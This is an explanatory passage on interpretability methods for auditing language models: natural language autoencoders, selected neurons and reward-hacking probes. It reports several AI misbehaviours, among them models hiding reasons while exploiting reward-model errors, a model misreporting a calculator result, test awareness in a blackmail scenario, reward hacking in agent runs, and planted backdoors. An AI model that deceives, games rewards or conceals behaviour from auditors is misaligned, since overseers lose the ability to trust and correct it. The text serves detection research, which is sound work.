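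The descriptions nevertheless contain many false claims. For example, an NLA given a text about Korean dynastic records named a source that the text did not mention. Claims were more often true when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the input text, because anyone can check those against the text. It is unknown whether the same signs of reliability hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

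A description can get a good reconstruction score without explaining the activation, because it may only identify that activation, much as a shelf mark identifies a library book. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

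*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs for the small model Qwen3-8B on tasks that resemble audits. All measures improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, some got worse while reconstruction kept improving, perhaps because details that helped the reconstructor displaced details that would help an auditor.

They also reduced false claims by having a model reward true statements and penalise false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. An auditor learns little from a description too vague to be wrong, so a low rate of false claims is not enough.

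Auditors have to choose what to describe because full coverage produces so much text. Describing all of a 10,000-token transcript would produce up to five million tokens, which would take a person about 250 hours to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens.

Human reviewers can read a small sample of descriptions and still find the evidence if it is spread out. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. At the lower rate, a person who read 20 descriptions from well-separated positions would have about a 95% chance of seeing it. Evidence confined to one or two tokens would be much easier to miss.

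### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the NLA descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they check by other means. The first two cases below come from the audit, and the third comes from a later experiment on the same model.

| Behaviour | Hypothesis from the descriptions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian | The model had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker | Staff found training examples with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language |
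| The model reported 491 when a rigged calculator returned 492 | It had worked out 491 before using the calculator | A tool that traces the influence of SAE features found that the earlier answer had more influence |
| The model gave an even number when asked for an odd one | It had noticed that its instructions rewarded even numbers | Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and altering the activations to match, produced more odd numbers |

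The training examples are the most convincing check because they exist independently of any method for reading activations, but only retraining without them could show that they caused the behaviour. The change from "reward" to "penalty" is less independent because it relies on the NLA's own reconstructor. But it outperformed a random change of activations, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect.

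In the calculator case, the descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. That conclusion depends on the absence of earlier mentions, which is weak evidence if NLAs often leave things out.

NLA descriptions do leave things out. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion. The researchers were using NLAs to find cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if a grading model found test awareness in any of the 50 descriptions.

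The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never expressed the suspicion in its text. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as the approximate background rate, but with so few transcripts the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence. A transcript is flagged if even one of its 50 descriptions is positive, so an error rate of 0.1% per description would by itself flag about 5% of transcripts.

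Two researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%. This agreement shows that the grader interprets descriptions as people do, but not that the descriptions are correct. To test whether they are correct, the team made prompts more realistic and, separately, pushed the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test". The flagged share generally moved in the expected direction.

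*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that these experiments cannot distinguish a belief about being tested from a representation of something that usually accompanies tests, such as artificial wording. Both would respond to the experiments in the same way. A better experiment would separate the two by using, for instance, a clumsy prompt from a real user and a polished prompt from an evaluation.

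### The automated auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured whether NLAs help with a complete investigation. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. Its training included invented documents about 52 such errors, and it had learned to act on 47 of them while hiding its reasons. One error was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate.

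An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the target and used various tools. To win, it had to discover that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. NLAs also improved results when agents could search all the training data, but not when they could search only the part containing the invented documents, because a simple search found those documents almost at once.

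NLAs helped agents connect an odd habit with its cause but did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found, so the benefit was narrower than a win rate suggests. The researchers also extended the grading rules of an earlier benchmark to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favours tools that provide such evidence.

The choice of layer mattered too. The team trained this NLA on a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model errors. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, although it often mentioned the individual habits. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs. Training one for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the preliminary training.

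### Neurons chosen by an agent

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for audits without training any new network. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and the words that their output promotes. The promoted words could reveal the "John" neuron that the description alone would miss.

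The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore most useful when an auditor has no labelled examples, as with a behaviour nobody has seen before. Once people have labelled enough cases, a trained classifier is probably the better choice.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find several kinds of planted behaviour, including *backdoors*, where a secret trigger changes what the model does. It requires the original model, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

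### Probes for reward hacking

Probes suit behaviours that an auditor can already define. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire describes probes for detecting reward hacking by agents. It found the underlying signal using simple synthetic code examples. The method takes a model's average activation over examples with a behaviour and subtracts its average over examples without it. This gives a direction, and activations further along it are more likely to indicate the behaviour.

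Synthetic examples are easy to label because whoever writes an example decides whether it contains cheating. But the direction may track something else the examples share, such as a style of code. Goodfire therefore looked for the ordinary web text that produced the strongest signal, and found passages about computers designed to do well on speed tests and about a program that hid information to cheat. These passages don't resemble coding exercises, which is good evidence that the direction tracks cheating more generally.

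According to Goodfire, the probes worked well outside their training data and caught cases that models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed. Those extra cases are the hardest for people to verify, because a person cannot easily tell subtle cheating from a false alarm when the transcript contains no visible sign of cheating.

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on which of three open models and three benchmarks it used. This count includes copying a remembered solution when the instructions forbid it, which is far less serious than tampering with a scoring program. As with METR's test transcripts, cheating is so common in these runs that a larger share of flags will be correct than where cheating is rare.

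The great advantage of probes is that they need little computation. Goodfire considers it slow and prohibitively expensive to have a second model read everything. If an activation has 5,000 numbers, a simple probe needs about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token. A reviewing model that uses 30 billion parameters per token needs about 60 billion, or six million times as many. Developers can therefore run probes on all activity and pause a training run that looks suspicious. An outsider who sees only a model's text cannot use probes.

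### Strong signals and relevant signals

An auditor who has time to study 40 neurons or features could start with those that are most active or that changed most in fine-tuning. Alternatively, the auditor could start with those whose descriptions match a suspected behaviour.

Ranking findings by strength can reveal problems that nobody suspected. For example, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations persistently mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. But many strong signals concern grammar, format or subject matter, so a person may study dozens without learning anything about safety.

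Brief signals can also disappear in an average. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over longer stretches of text to save money. This made secret words harder to recover, because the words appeared in the descriptions mostly at the start of the model's answer. Signs that a model had invented a result ran through the whole invented passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the averaged stretch was longer than the passage.

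Ranking findings by their relevance to a suspicion uses human time better when the suspicion is right. In the auditing benchmark, agents with all the training data expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. They did worse than agents that had only the earlier data, which contained the invented documents. Faults in the labels also carry over into relevance rankings.

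For a fine-tuned model, a sensible compromise is to look first for what changed and then rank the changes by relevance and severity. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs to describe how a fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original's. They recovered the secret word this way for most of the models they had trained to conceal one.

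The auditor should also include some random units. If a person can study 40 units, the auditor could choose 20 relevant ones, ten with the largest changes and ten at random, then shuffle them so that the person does not know which are which. If the person finds the random units as suspicious as the others, either the selection or the person's judgment is not working. However, ten random units cannot show how common a problem is among a million neurons.

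### Planted behaviours as ground truth

Researchers can compare a model's verdict on a transcript with human labels, but people cannot reliably label an activation by looking at it. Researchers therefore need interpretability findings that predict something observable.

Bazzani and Mossing built two such tests, neither of which needs an expert to interpret an activation. In one, Qwen3-8B had to look up information with a broken tool, so any result it reported was invented. In the other, it answered multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading hint. To find out whether the hint had influenced an answer, the researchers removed it and checked whether the answer changed.

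NLA results on the hint test stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing cite other work in which several methods for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. Before asking people to study activations, an auditor should check whether reading the transcript would give the same answer.

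Models with planted behaviours allow a more complete test because their makers know what an auditor should find. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, and has also tested its audits on models trained to overtly sabotage the company. Researchers can use such models to learn which tools help and how often an audit finds a known problem. They can also measure false alarms by including unmodified models without telling auditors which are which.

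The chocolate-recipe benchmark used only one model with a planted hidden motive. Repeating the audit measures how consistently agents solve that case, but provides little evidence about other hidden motives. Planted behaviours may also leave clearer traces than problems that arise by accident during ordinary training, and they cannot show how common such problems are.

People who build models with backdoors also know things that an auditor would not. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 small models by altering the models' activations along a chosen direction. A direction based on general questions worked no better than random ones. A direction based on the secret trigger worked better, but a real user would not know the trigger.

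A tool that found the hidden behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models would probably miss fewer than about 5% of behaviours planted in the same way, but it could still miss most of the behaviours that nobody has thought to plant.
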